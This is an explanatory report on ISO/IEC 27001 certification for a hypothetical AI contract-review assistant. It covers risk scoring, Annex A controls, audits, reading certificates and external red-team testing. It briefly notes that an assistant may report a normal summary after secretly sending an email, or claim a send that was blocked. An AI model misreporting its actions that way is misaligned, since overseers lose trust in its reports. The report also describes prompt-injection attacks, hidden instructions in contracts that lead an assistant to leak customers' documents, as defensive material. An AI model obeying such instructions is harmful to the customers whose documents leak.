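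| 10. Improvement | Records of failures and corrective actions | An explanation of how somebody changed the system prompt without approval |

Clause 4 requires the firm to consider where its activities depend on those of other organisations, in this case the model supplier and the cloud provider. The firm must also decide which requirements of interested parties it will address. For example, if a contract with a law firm forbids anyone to train a model on the law firm's documents, that term can become a requirement of the management system.

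Clause 5 makes top management responsible for providing resources and for building security into the organisation's processes. Directors can delegate the work to a programmer, but they remain answerable for whether the management system achieves its purpose. Clause 7 requires the organisation to determine what skills the work needs and to keep evidence that its people have them. For an AI system, those skills may include defending against prompt injection, which a programmer with ten years' experience of web security may never have dealt with.

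Clause 8 requires risk assessments at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. The standard does not define "significant", but giving an assistant the power to send email almost certainly counts, and replacing the rented model probably does too. Clause 8 also requires the firm to control any outside services that are relevant to its management system.

The firm has to choose internal auditors who can be objective and impartial. The programmer who wrote the retrieval code should not audit it, so a company of 60 people may need to train somebody from another department or hire a consultant. The directors then review the audit results, along with customer feedback, the state of the risk treatment plan and any trends in failures.

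Clause 10 requires a firm to investigate problems as well as correct them. Suppose an internal audit finds that somebody edited the live system prompt without approval. Besides restoring the old prompt, the firm must find out why the edit was possible, check whether anyone could change the retrieval code in the same way, and later review whether its remedy worked.

### One amendment and a slow revision

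The 2022 edition was still current in August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 27001*. ISO (2024) has amended it once, adding climate change to the matters an organisation considers under clause 4, as ControlForge's practitioner guide *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2026) explains. The amendment has no particular bearing on AI.

ISO/IEC 27000, an overview of the whole family of standards, changed more in 2026. ISO/IEC 27001 takes its definitions from the latest edition of this overview. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27000:2026* reports that the new edition defines only the terms it uses and is "no longer a terminology document". Some terms in ISO/IEC 27001 may therefore have lost their official definitions. The certification body DQS points out in *ISO/IEC 27000:2026 released* that the new edition does not directly affect existing certificates.

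Annex A, the standard's list of reference controls, comes from ISO/IEC 27002, a companion document that the responsible committee is preparing to update. The update could add AI, but work on it has only just begun. According to a committee member writing in ISO27001security's *Generic infosec controls*, the editors asked about 800 experts in May 2026 which controls were missing. AI governance and security was among the most popular suggestions, but only about 4% of the experts had answered. The committee expects to discuss further comments in March 2027, and several years of drafting will follow. Until the update is published, organisations will have to apply controls that do not mention AI.

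### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A contains 93 controls in four themes. The 37 organisational controls cover areas such as policies, suppliers and incidents. Eight concern people, including background checks and training, and 14 concern physical security, such as locks and the disposal of equipment. The remaining 34 are technological and include most of the controls that would shape an AI product.

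The previous edition had 114 controls in 14 categories. According to ISMS.online's *What is Annex A, and what has changed?*, the 2022 edition has fewer because the list was condensed, and 11 of its controls are new. These include data leakage prevention, secure coding and monitoring activities, as ISMS.online's *Everything you need to know about the ISO 27001 2022 standard update* shows.

Under clause 6, an organisation first decides which controls its risks require. It can design these controls itself or take them from any source. Only then does it compare them with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any necessary controls. The contract-review firm could therefore adopt a provision of EN 304 223 or a design pattern from a research paper as one of its controls.

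The organisation records the result in a Statement of Applicability. This lists the necessary controls, explains why each is included, shows whether the organisation has implemented it, and justifies leaving out any Annex A control. A control can appear in the statement before it is working, as long as the statement makes that clear.

Published examples vary in how much they explain. Thomas' *Statement of Applicability* (2025) gives each control's full wording and a written justification. Microlise's *ISO 27001:2022 Controls* justifies controls with short codes instead, such as "BR/BP/RRA" for threat intelligence. In common templates, these stand for business requirements, best practice and the results of a risk assessment. A reader learns that Microlise applies the control, but not which risk led to it. A customer of an AI company would need that information to tell whether the company had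 considered prompt injection.

### Hidden instructions in a contract, from assessment to acceptance

ISO/IEC 27001 requires criteria for assessing and accepting risks, and a method that gives "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. It does not require numerical scores. The contract-review firm might define the following scale.

| Score | Likelihood within a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
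| 1 | Under 1% | No confidential information leaks |
| 2 | 1% to under 5% | Details from one document leak |
| 3 | 5% to under 20% | A few of one customer's documents leak |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | Most of one customer's documents leak |
| 5 | Over 50% | Several customers' documents leak |

The firm multiplies the two scores. It lets a risk's owner accept a result of 6 or less and requires treatment for anything higher.

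The firm identifies this risk: "Hidden instructions in an uploaded contract make the assistant email the customer's other agreements to an outsider." It names the product director as the risk owner because she can delay a release or switch off the email tool.

**Scoring it.** The assistant still has the naive design, in which one model reads everything and can use both tools. The firm's testers plant instructions in 300 invented contracts, and 30 of them cause a leak, a rate of 10%. The firm guesses that its customers will upload five hostile contracts a year. If each has an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the likelihood of at least one leak is:

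```
1 − (1 − 0.10)^5 ≈ 0.41
```

A likelihood of 41% scores 4. The impact also scores 4, because the assistant can search all of a customer's documents. The risk scores 16, well above the limit.

**Choosing a treatment.** The firm could avoid much of the risk by removing the email tool, but customers pay for it. Insurance could cover some of the cost of a leak without making one less likely. The director decides to keep the tool and reduce the risk.

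**Selecting controls.** The programmers redesign the assistant so that a model without tools reads the contracts, and the search covers only documents the lawyer has selected. Ordinary code blocks emails to any address she did not supply, and she approves each email to an outsider. When the firm compares these measures with Annex A, it notices control 5.22, which covers changes to suppliers' services. The firm had not planned for the supplier replacing the model after the tests, so it adds a rule to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

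**Recording the decisions.** The Statement of Applicability covers all 93 controls and any others the firm needs. These are some of its entries:

| Control | Included? | Justification | Implemented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.22 Changes to supplier services | Yes | A new model may be easier to manipulate | Yes |
| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Yes | The assistant could email documents to outsiders | Yes |
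| 8.16 Monitoring activities | Yes | Repeated blocked emails may reveal an attack | No, due 31 January |
| 8.27 Secure system architecture | Yes | Text in a contract must not choose the assistant's actions | Yes |
| 8.29 Security testing | Yes | The firm needs evidence that the new design works | Yes |
| Firm's own control: approval of outside emails | Yes | The lawyer knows who may see each document | Yes |
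| 8.30 Outsourced development | No | Employees write all the code; the supplier controls cover the rented model | Not applicable |

A separate risk treatment plan names who will finish the monitoring and by when. The product director approves that plan.

**Recalculating the risk.** The testers run another 300 hostile contracts against the new design, and none causes a leak. That does not prove the rate is zero. If it were above about 1%, a run of 300 tests without a leak would happen less than 5% of the time, so the firm uses 1% as a cautious estimate:

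```
1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099
1 − (1 − 0.0099)^5 ≈ 0.049
```

A likelihood of 4.9% scores 2. The impact falls to 3 because the assistant can now reach only the few documents the lawyer selected. The remaining risk scores 6, and the product director signs and dates her acceptance of it. She cannot rely on the monitoring when making this decision because it is not yet in place.

The result only just meets the limit. With six hostile contracts a year instead of five, the likelihood would be about 5.8%, the score would be 9, and the firm would have to treat the risk further. The number of hostile contracts was a guess, and the estimate covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried. A determined opponent could invent others. Writing these assumptions down at least lets an auditor or the firm's next product director question them.

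Multiplying scores can also hide serious risks. A leak of several customers' documents with a likelihood just under 1% would score 1 × 5 = 5, so a single manager could accept it without treatment. ISO/IEC 27001 lets the firm decide whether to require the directors to approve every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its total score.

### Controls that matter most for an AI system

These controls are not written specifically for AI, so the right-hand column shows one reasonable way for the firm to apply them.

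| Control | What it could mean for the contract-review firm |
|---|---|
| 5.9 Inventory | List the model version, system prompt, search index and tool logins, with an owner for each |
| 5.19 Supplier relationships | Assess the model supplier before sending it any contracts |
| 5.20 Supplier agreements | Agree terms on training, retention of data and notice of incidents |
| 5.21 Technology supply chain | Find out which other companies the supplier relies on to run the model |
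| 5.22 Changes to supplier services | Repeat the hostile-contract tests when the model changes |
| 5.23 Cloud services | Plan how to leave the supplier and have the data deleted |
| 8.8 Technical vulnerabilities | Follow reports of new injection methods as well as software flaws |
| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Check outgoing emails and links with code outside the model |
| 8.25 Secure development life cycle | Apply the same release rules to prompts as to code |
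| 8.26 Application security requirements | Specify whom the assistant may email and who must approve it |
| 8.27 Secure system architecture | Design on the assumption that any contract may be hostile |
| 8.28 Secure coding | Treat the model's output as untrusted when code acts on it |
| 8.29 Security testing | Include hostile contracts in the test plan, with a pass mark |
| 8.31 Separate environments | Test with invented contracts and an email tool that delivers nothing |

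Control 8.27 comes closest to requiring that systems be secure by design. An organisation that uses it must establish, document and apply principles for engineering secure systems whenever it develops a system. The guidance is in ISO/IEC 27002, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). The guidance recommends building security into every layer of a design, analysing new technology for risks, and reviewing the design against known attack patterns. Its suggested principles include "security by design", "least privilege", "assume breach" and "distrust input from external applications". The last principle should also apply to a contract from the other side of a negotiation.

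The control does not require any of those principles, because they come from ISO/IEC 27002, which is guidance. In practice, an auditor holds the firm to the principles it has written down. If the firm adopts least privilege and then gives one model unrestricted search and email, the auditor can show that it has broken its own rule. This is harder to show if the firm has only promised to "consider security at all times".

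The guidance on secure coding covers software in general, but it also suits AI well. It suggests checking that a complex algorithm's output is within safe limits before an application uses it. The checking code is simple, so it is easier to prove correct. A rule that blocks unknown email addresses is one example of such a check.

For control 8.29, the guidance recommends that the development team test first and that independent testers then confirm that the system works "as expected and only as expected". It also suggests penetration testing. The control itself requires only that the firm define and carry out security testing processes, so the firm could satisfy it without hiring a penetration tester or including a hostile contract in its tests.

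Data leakage prevention needs some adaptation. The guidance suggests monitoring email, quarantining messages that contain sensitive information, and letting the data's owner approve exports. However, nearly everything the assistant sends contains text from somebody's contract, so a tool that looks for confidential wording would constantly flag legitimate messages. Checking who is about to receive which document would be more useful. Having the lawyer approve exports also fits the guidance, since the lawyer's employer controls the document.

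### Where the controls differ from the other schemes

ISO/IEC 27001 is looser than Cyber Essentials on software updates. Control 8.8 requires an organisation to find out about vulnerabilities, evaluate its exposure and take appropriate measures, but it does not set a 14-day limit as Cyber Essentials does. The guidance accepts a delay if an organisation cannot test an update properly. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 27001 could therefore be slower to fix its servers than one with only basic Cyber Essentials, as long as it had assessed the risk.

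That flexibility helps with weaknesses that have no update, such as prompt injection. When no fix exists, the guidance on 8.8 suggests measures such as switching off the affected feature, adding access controls and monitoring more closely. All of these could limit the harm from an injected instruction, if the firm treats the assistant's tendency to follow such instructions as a vulnerability.

Some Annex A controls also go further than equivalent parts of EN 304 223 or Cyber Essentials. Control 8.15 requires a firm to analyse its logs as well as keep them, while EN 304 223 only recommends analysis. Control 8.13 requires it to maintain and regularly test backups, which Cyber Essentials does not. Control 8.10 requires deletion of information that is no longer needed, so it can cover the data of a law firm that cancels its subscription while the assistant stays in service. The guidance adds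 that an organisation should obtain evidence of deletion from any supplier that carries it out. These controls help customers only if the firm providing the assistant includes them in its Statement of Applicability and implements them.

### ISO/IEC 27090 and the threats to AI systems

Firms that don't know where to begin with AI risks can now consult ISO/IEC 27090, an international reference on security threats to AI systems. ISO and IEC published it on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute. It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. It offers only guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

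According to ISO27001security, *ISO/IEC 27090* covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, prompt injection, model theft, evasion (crafting an input to mislead a model) and membership inference (working out whether particular data was in the training set). It spends about a page on each threat, explaining how it works, what harm it could cause, and how to detect and mitigate it. Annexes match attacks to the stages of an AI system's life and to the assets they affect, and describe AI versions of conventional attacks.

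The contract-review firm could use this list when it identifies risks under clause 6. It would probably set aside some threats quickly. For example, the firm trains no model, so it would treat data poisoning as a question for its supplier. It would need to assess prompt injection fully. Since controls can come from any source, the firm could also copy a mitigation from ISO/IEC 27090 into its Statement of Applicability.

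ISO27001security criticises the list for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely disregarding bugs, design flaws and malicious insiders. For instance, a bug in the retrieval code could show one customer another's contracts without any attack. The firm would still have to identify that risk itself, because ISO/IEC 27001 covers loss of confidentiality from any cause.

### Conforming without dealing with the risk

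The main objection to relying on ISO/IEC 27001 for an AI product is that the organisation writes its own list of risks. If nobody at the contract-review firm thinks of hostile contracts, no control will address them, and every document can still look complete. The firm could also identify the risk and accept it untreated. The standard's introduction describes it as a way to assess whether an organisation can meet its "own information security requirements", and those requirements may be weak.

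Annex A lists controls but not the attacks they are meant to stop, so it does not solve this. The committee member who described the revision of ISO/IEC 27002 complains that the standard does not explicitly describe risks and notably omits ransomware. A firm could go through all 93 controls without being prompted to ask what white text in a contract might do.

The open-ended method does have the advantage of covering new threats without a new edition of the standard. ISO and IEC published the current edition in October 2022, about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A fixed list of threats from that month would probably have left out the attacks that matter most to this firm. Because clause 8 requires a new assessment after significant changes, certified organisations should have had to consider such attacks when they adopted language models.

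Defenders of the standard can also reply that auditors may challenge an incomplete risk assessment. The firm has to identify risks to the confidentiality of information within its scope, which includes customers' contracts. An auditor who sees that the assistant reads outsiders' documents and sends email can ask where the firm assessed the risk of combining the two. If the firm has no answer, the auditor can cite clause 6, and also clause 8 if the firm added the email tool after its last assessment. The publication of ISO/IEC 27090 makes it harder for the firm to argue that nobody could have expected prompt injection.

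This reply works best when the firm has left the risk out of its assessment, and only if the auditor knows enough about AI to notice. It also partly works when the firm gives the risk an implausibly low score, because Clause 6 requires a "realistic likelihood" and an auditor can reject a score of 1 that rests only on the supplier's marketing. But if the firm offers a few failed injection attempts as evidence, an auditor without better tests may struggle to show that the score is wrong.

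The reply is weakest when the firm states the risk honestly and accepts it. If the firm had set its acceptance limit at 16 instead of 6, the product director could have approved the naive design despite its 41% annual chance of leaking most of a customer's documents. An auditor could ask whether that limit suits the firm's policy and contracts, and a promise to keep documents confidential would be a strong argument against it. However, ISO/IEC 27001 sets no maximum level of risk. The firm can conform with the weakness still in its product if the criteria, the score and the director's signature are in order and no other commitment contradicts them.

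## How an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is awarded and what it covers

A certification body has to audit the contract-review firm's management system, because the firm cannot certify its own risk decisions. A customer who relies on the certificate is trusting that body's auditors.

### UKAS, the certification body and the client

In the UK, UKAS assesses certification bodies, which audit their clients. UKAS is a private company that distributes no profits and performs a public role. According to UKAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the government's policy is to recognise a UK-based body's accreditation only if it comes from UKAS.

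UKAS uses an international standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, to assess bodies that certify management systems. Under the standard, a certification body may not advise a client on building the system it will later audit, and the people who carry out the audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate. These rules matter because the client chooses and pays the certification body, so a lenient one could attract firms that want an easy audit. Accreditation is the main outside check on that.

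AI suppliers are often American, and their certification bodies may be accredited outside the UK. National accreditation bodies recognise each other's work under global arrangements, so a UK customer can normally treat a foreign accredited certificate like one accredited by UKAS. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* describes the single organisation that has managed these arrangements since 1 January 2026. The organisation combines two older bodies, one of them the International Accreditation Forum (IAF).

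### Extra rules for auditing information security

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to audits of any management system, including those for quality or the environment. ISO (2024) added rules for information security in ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, which replaced the 2015 edition. These rules cover auditors' knowledge and experience, conflicts of interest, the wording of certificates and the length of audits. An annex gives guidance on reviewing the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. AI does not appear in any of the headings, so the firm should ask its certification body for an auditor who has examined AI products before.

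To set the length of an audit, the certification body looks up a starting number of days based on how many people work under the client's control, then adjusts it for factors such as the complexity of the client's systems. ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 widened the definition of who counts towards that headcount, and usd AG's *New Requirements of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* rates this as the change that most affects audit planning.

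Suppose the contract-review firm has four freelance programmers as well as its 60 employees. The count starts at 64. If 15 of the employees do the same sales job, the certification body may count them as fewer than 15 under the new edition, since an auditor would learn little more from interviewing all of them than from interviewing a few.

Total audit time does not normally depend on where people work. European Accreditation's *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, for multisite (C.6)* quotes a rule that allows a certification body to calculate the time for each office separately and add up the results only if this produces a longer audit, so a firm cannot shorten its audit by dividing itself into small offices.

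Headcount is a rough guide to how much an auditor has to examine. A 64-person estate agency would have the same starting figure for audit time as the contract-review firm, although it has no software that reads strangers' documents and sends email. The firm's customers depend on the certification body to allow extra time for the assistant.

Auditors can also do more of the work remotely than before. A certification body used to need its accreditation body's approval if remote work would exceed 30% of the planned on-site time. According to ANSI, that rule has been removed, and the audit report must now describe how much of the audit was remote and how well that worked.

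### From the first audit to renewal

A certificate normally lasts three years. If the contract-review firm applied early in 2027, its audits might follow this timetable:

| Date | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Stage 1 audit | The auditor reads the scope, risk assessment, Statement of Applicability and internal audit results, and judges whether the firm is ready |
| May 2027 | Stage 2 audit | The auditor compares those documents with what staff do |
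| June 2027 | Decision | Someone who took no part in the audit reviews the findings and grants the certificate |
| By June 2028 | First surveillance audit | The auditor rechecks part of the system and follows up earlier findings |
| 2029 | Second surveillance audit | The auditor checks other parts |
| Spring 2030 | Recertification audit | The auditor reviews the whole system before the certificate expires |

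Stage 1 can save the firm from an expensive failure at stage 2. If the firm has never carried out an internal audit, for example, the auditor will see this in the documents, and the firm can postpone stage 2 until it has done one.

An auditor who finds that the firm has not met a requirement records a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can amount to a major one.

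For instance, the contract-review firm has promised to repeat its hostile-contract tests whenever the supplier changes the model. The auditor asks for the results from the last three changes. If the firm has two sets and forgot the third, the nonconformity is probably minor. If it has none and nobody noticed, it is probably major, because the firm cannot know whether its defence against prompt injection still works.

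The firm can receive its certificate despite minor nonconformities once the certification body has accepted its plan to correct them. If a nonconformity is major, the certification body must first verify that the firm has fixed the problem and dealt with its cause. If the certification body cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

A certification body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate between audits, or reduce its scope. It can make an extra visit to investigate a complaint or to add a new activity to the scope. The 2024 rules include new requirements for the length of audits that extend the scope, according to IAF (2024).

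A yearly audit is infrequent for a product that changes every week. If the firm gave its assistant a calendar tool in July 2027, a month after certification, it could sell the new version for eleven months before an auditor returned. ISO/IEC 27001 would require the firm to assess the risks before the change, but nobody outside the firm would have checked that assessment. When the auditor did return, the first surveillance audit might concentrate on other parts of the system.

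### What the auditor examines

The auditor gathers evidence from records, interviews and observation. To check how the firm controls its system prompt, the auditor might pick a few changes from the version history and ask for the record of who approved each one. The auditor could then ask a programmer what she does when a change is urgent, and watch her try to edit the live prompt without approval to see whether the system blocks the edit.

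The auditor decides how many records to check, and a small sample can miss occasional lapses, as in a Cyber Essentials Plus audit. Suppose the firm changed its prompt 40 times in a year and four changes had no approval. If the auditor picked five changes at random, the chance of missing all four would be:

```
C(36, 5) / C(40, 5) = 376,992 / 658,008 ≈ 0.57
```

An experienced auditor may do better than chance by choosing changes made late at night or just before a release. Certification bodies warn about the limits of sampling. EY CertifyPoint (2026) refers to the "inherent limitations of sample-based certification assessments" on a certificate for Google's cloud business under ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and offers no assurance about the organisation's performance.

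The auditor can ask for the report of a penetration test that the firm commissioned, check that somebody fixed the problems it identified, and question why the tester attacked only the four servers and not the assistant. The audit does not include a penetration test by the auditor, who would not, for example, upload a hostile contract. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), which the certification body issued to Microsoft, warns that these audits are "not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity" and that the certificate does not guarantee against breaches.

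Google Cloud publishes a list, dated 16 July 2026, with separate columns for ISO 27001 certification and its penetration testing report. "Generative AI on Vertex AI" is marked under ISO 27001 but not under penetration testing. Google may well have tested that service in other ways, but the service's ISO certification is not evidence that it did.

### The end of the 2013 edition

Under the timetable in UKAS's *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, organisations certified to the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 had three years, until 31 October 2025, to move to the 2022 edition. Certification bodies had to use the new edition for all first-time certifications from 31 October 2023.

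Certificates to the 2013 edition became invalid after 31 October 2025, even if part of their normal three-year term remained. According to Bright Defense's *ISO 27001:2022 Deadline Puts Legacy Certificates At Risk*, certification bodies set that date as the expiry for those issued during the transition. BSI told organisations that missed the deadline that they would have to restart the certification process. Before the deadline, SGS's *Last Chance to Transition to ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and Next Steps* (2025) warned holders that they could lose business and break contracts that required a valid certificate.

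### Reading a certificate

The certificate that Schellman issued to Microsoft in May 2024 contains most of what a customer needs to check:

| Item | Microsoft's certificate | What a customer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Edition | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | That it is not the 2013 edition |
| Scope statement | The ISMS supporting Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services in Azure's public and government clouds | That it covers the service the customer uses |
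| Sites | Listed over six pages | That they include the places where staff build and run the service |
| Statement of Applicability | Version 2024.01 | That any copy the supplier provides is the same version |
| Certification body | Schellman Compliance, LLC | That the certificate shows an accreditation mark or names the accreditation body |
| Expiry | 17 June 2026 | That the date has not passed |

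This copy, which the Thai drinks company Osotspa published on its website, fails the check in the last row because it expired in June 2026. A customer would need the current certificate from Microsoft. The expiry date does not mean that Microsoft has lost its certification.

The scope statement needs the closest reading, because a management system can cover a whole organisation or only some of its functions. Suppose the contract-review firm certified only "the provision of sales and support services from Leeds". The auditor would examine how support staff there handle customers' details, but not how programmers in another office build the assistant. The certificate would still carry the firm's name and the same standard number, so a hurried customer who saw it on the firm's home page might assume that it covered the product.

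A scope can also leave out AI because it covers a different product. EY CertifyPoint (2025) issued Google an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that applies only to advertising products for enterprise customers. A customer who asked whether Google was certified could receive this certificate, which is valid but does not cover a rented Gemini model.

More detailed scope statements make such gaps easier to find. Schellman's certificate for the software company OneTrust lists the departments in scope, including research and development, and gives the date of the Statement of Applicability. A customer should ask why if a software company's list omits the department that writes the code.

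A client with few or no offices can also be certified, but the certificate must state that the client's activities are remote. A missing street address is therefore not necessarily suspicious.

### Unaccredited and false certificates

Anyone in the UK can set up a company and sell ISO/IEC 27001 certificates without accreditation. QMSUK's *ISO 27001 certification explained* describes some providers without UKAS accreditation as "trusted" and presents the choice as a balance of credibility, flexibility and cost. It also suggests that some businesses can be certified in as little as 45 days. QMSUK has a commercial interest in this advice. A 45-day-old management system also has few records for an auditor to sample.

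The Department for Business and Trade's *Conformity assessment and accreditation* notes concern among UK certification bodies about the growing number of organisations that offer certification without UKAS accreditation. The department recognises only UKAS accreditation as an "authoritative statement" of competence.

A certification body can be accredited for some work but not for other work. This used to cause confusion, because a customer who found the body on UKAS's website might assume that all its certificates were accredited. UKAS (2023) therefore prohibits a body from issuing unaccredited certificates in any area for which it is accredited, and requires every accredited certificate to carry the UKAS symbol or refer to UKAS. There are exceptions, for example for a body still working towards accreditation in a new area. UKAS has since replaced this version of the policy with a fourth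 edition, which its *Certification Body accreditation* dates to April 2025.

Customers can check a certificate for free on CertCheck, a public database that UKAS launched in June 2022. They can search by company name or certificate number and set an alert for any change in a supplier's status. Accredited certification bodies must provide data on all their certified clients, so UKAS (2022) tells users that a company missing from the database does not hold a UKAS-accredited certificate. After a year, CertCheck contained more than 400,000 certifications, and UKAS reported that it had helped identify counterfeits and false claims of accreditation.

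A company missing from CertCheck may still have a certificate accredited in another country. NQA's *Certificate Validation* recommends a second tool for worldwide checks, and customers can also ask the certification body. They should get its contact details from another source, because a forger could put a false phone number on the certificate.

### The products that AI providers have certified

Four large providers of AI models publicly describe their ISO/IEC 27001 certification. Microsoft's entry in the table below comes from its expired 2024 certificate. The others come from the providers' own summaries: OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), Google Cloud's July 2026 list, and an Anthropic support page.

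| Provider | AI products named | Model training named? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Azure OpenAI Service, Azure AI Services, Azure Machine Learning, Copilot for Security and others | No |
| OpenAI | API Platform, Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise, and the versions of ChatGPT for education, teachers and healthcare | No |
| Google | Generative AI on Vertex AI, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Gemini Code Assist, the Gemini app and others | No |
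| Anthropic | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API | No |

A provider's certificate may cover one version of a service but not another. Microsoft's 2024 certificate covered Azure OpenAI Service in its public cloud but not in Azure Government, its separate cloud for US public bodies. Anthropic's page is about commercial products and directs users of its Free, Pro and Max plans elsewhere. OpenAI's list of certified enterprise products does not include the free version of ChatGPT. If an employee of the contract-review firm pasted an agreement into a personal chatbot account, the firm could not assume that the provider's certificate covered that account.

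OpenAI's descriptions of its certification differ on which products it covers. Its product list includes Codex and the healthcare and teachers' versions of ChatGPT, but *Security & privacy* and the announcement on OpenAI's *Trust Portal* list only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI may have extended the scope after it wrote the shorter descriptions. The difference would not affect the contract-review firm if it rented an OpenAI model through the API, which all three sources include. A customer that wanted to use Codex would need to check the certificate itself.

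Product names also change faster than certificates. Google (2025) published a certificate for hosting health data that includes "Vertex AI Colab Enterprise". Google's 2026 list has no product of that name but has "Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Colab Enterprise", which appears to be the same service. A customer who cannot find a product should ask whether the supplier has renamed it before concluding that it is out of scope.

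None of the four providers lists training its models as a certified activity. Microsoft's scope statement comes closest, because it includes the "development, operations, and infrastructure" of its online services. It also covers Azure Machine Learning, which customers can use to train their own models. But OpenAI trained the GPT models that Azure OpenAI Service provides, so Microsoft's development work would not include collecting their training data.

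Training may still be in scope. A company may use the same staff, networks and access rules for training as for its API, and its auditor may have examined them together, but a customer cannot establish that from a list of products. OpenAI says its separate management system for AI under ISO/IEC 42001 covers its "AI products and models". Its description of the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate mentions only services.

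### What the contract-review firm can infer from its supplier's certificate

Suppose the firm's model supplier has a current, accredited certificate whose scope is "the information security management system supporting the API". The firm can reasonably conclude that auditors found a working process for managing security risks to that service. The supplier should have people responsible for handling incidents, controls on who can access customers' requests, and records that an auditor has sampled. It should also have assessed the risk of someone stealing the weights from the copy of the model that answers requests, because that copy is part of the service.

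The firm needs the Statement of Applicability to find out which controls the supplier applies. OpenAI's Trust Portal lists one. If the statement excludes a control that matters to the firm, such as deleting information, the firm can ask about it before sending any contracts.

The certificate gives the firm no reason to believe that the model resists prompt injection. The firm also cannot conclude that the training data is free of poisoned documents, particularly if training may be out of scope. The supplier could train future models on the firm's contracts without breaching ISO/IEC 27001 if the supplier's terms and the law allowed it.

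The supplier's certificate also does not cover the firm's own work. The supplier's auditor never saw the firm's retrieval code, system prompt or email tool. The firm would mislead its customers if it advertised its assistant as "ISO 27001 certified" because the rented model came from a certified supplier.

The supplier's certificate is still useful when the firm seeks its own certification. The firm's auditor will ask how it assessed the model supplier, and a dated note showing that somebody checked the certificate's scope, expiry date and accreditation would be good evidence. An unread certificate would be much weaker evidence, especially if it turned out to cover a different product. If the firm rents an OpenAI model through Azure, the note should cover Microsoft's certificate, because Microsoft runs the service that receives the contracts. The firm would have to ask separately about the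 security of the model's training, which OpenAI carried out.

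## Testing and certifying the AI system itself

The contract-review firm could hold both certificates even if nobody outside it had ever tested its assistant with a hostile document. To learn how the assistant would handle one, the firm needs an external test, in which it hires outsiders to attack the product.

### What an external test covers

A thorough test of an AI system has four parts. Testing companies may sell them separately, so the firm should check what a quotation for "a penetration test" includes.

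In an application and API penetration test, the tester looks for mistakes in the product's own code. For example, a tester with accounts at two invented law firms could sign in to one account and change the document number in a request to see whether the server returns the other firm's contract. Neither a Cyber Essentials Plus assessor nor an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would try this.

In red teaming, testers try to make the model misuse its tools. They write contracts and messages containing instructions that the assistant should not follow, then check both its answers and the log of its tool calls. They need the log because the assistant can return a normal summary after sending an email it should not have sent, or say it has sent a file when the firm's code blocked the attempt.

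To check for leaked data, testers can put a unique phrase in each test customer's contracts and search for it where it does not belong, such as in answers to another customer or in logs that all staff can read. They also look for passwords and API keys in the system prompt and in the code that the website sends to customers' browsers.

A permissions review compares what each login can do with what the product needs. The assistant's email login only needs to send messages, but it may also have permission to read and delete everything in the mailbox. The testers can find this in the settings without attacking anything.

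Testers can draw on guidance such as ETSI's technical report *Security Testing of AI* (2024). Another ETSI report covers the testing of machine-learning systems more broadly, with measures of correctness, robustness, bias and security. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* highlights that report's advice on risk-based testing, which means spending the most effort where a failure would do the most harm.

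### An engagement at the contract-review firm

Suppose the firm has redesigned its assistant as described earlier, and its own testers have run 300 hostile contracts through it without a leak. The firm now hires an outside company for two weeks.

The two companies first agree on the scope and rules in writing. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in the UK, so the testers need permission from whoever controls each machine. The firm can let them attack its own code and its four servers, within the cloud provider's rules, but not the model supplier's machines. It should also check that the supplier's terms allow hostile prompts.

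The testers work on a copy of the assistant that contains only invented contracts and can deliver email only to mailboxes they control. The copy must have the same model version, system prompt and permissions as the live product, or the results will not apply to that product. The rules also specify whom to call if something breaks, and require the testers to stop if they find real customers' data. If the testers use AI agents of their own, the firm should block the copy's other routes to the internet, to prevent a break-in like those Anthropic disclosed.

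The firm gives the testers the source code and the system prompt because they have only ten working days, while a real attacker may have months. Starting them with only a customer account would give some idea of how hard an outsider would find the attack, but they would lose time to guesswork that they could spend on attacks.

Next, the testers write a threat model. The most likely attacker is the other party to a negotiation, who wants to see the customer's other agreements. Before testing starts, the testers define success for that attacker as getting text from any other document to a place where whoever wrote the draft can read it. The firm's own testers had used a narrower definition that counted only emails.

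The test set has 30 hostile contracts that differ in the purpose, wording and position of their hidden instructions. It also has 30 harmless contracts to check that the assistant is still useful, because one that refused to read anything would resist every attack. The testers keep the hostile contracts secret until they report their results, so that the firm's programmers can't adjust the product to pass.

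A model can respond differently to the same input, so the testers run each hostile contract ten times, which makes 300 trials. They also test the web application and review the permissions. They report four findings:

| Finding | How often it happened | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a document number opens another customer's contract | Every time | Critical | The server checks who owns the document on every request |
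| The answer page loads an image from an outside address that contains a confidential price | 6 of 300 trials | High | Code removes outside images from answers |
| A summary leaves out an unfavourable clause | 21 of 300 trials | Medium | No complete fix; the firm warns lawyers and links each summary to the full text |
| The email login can read the mailbox | Found in the settings | Medium | A login that can only send |

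The most serious finding is an ordinary programming mistake, unrelated to the model, that anyone with a customer account could exploit.

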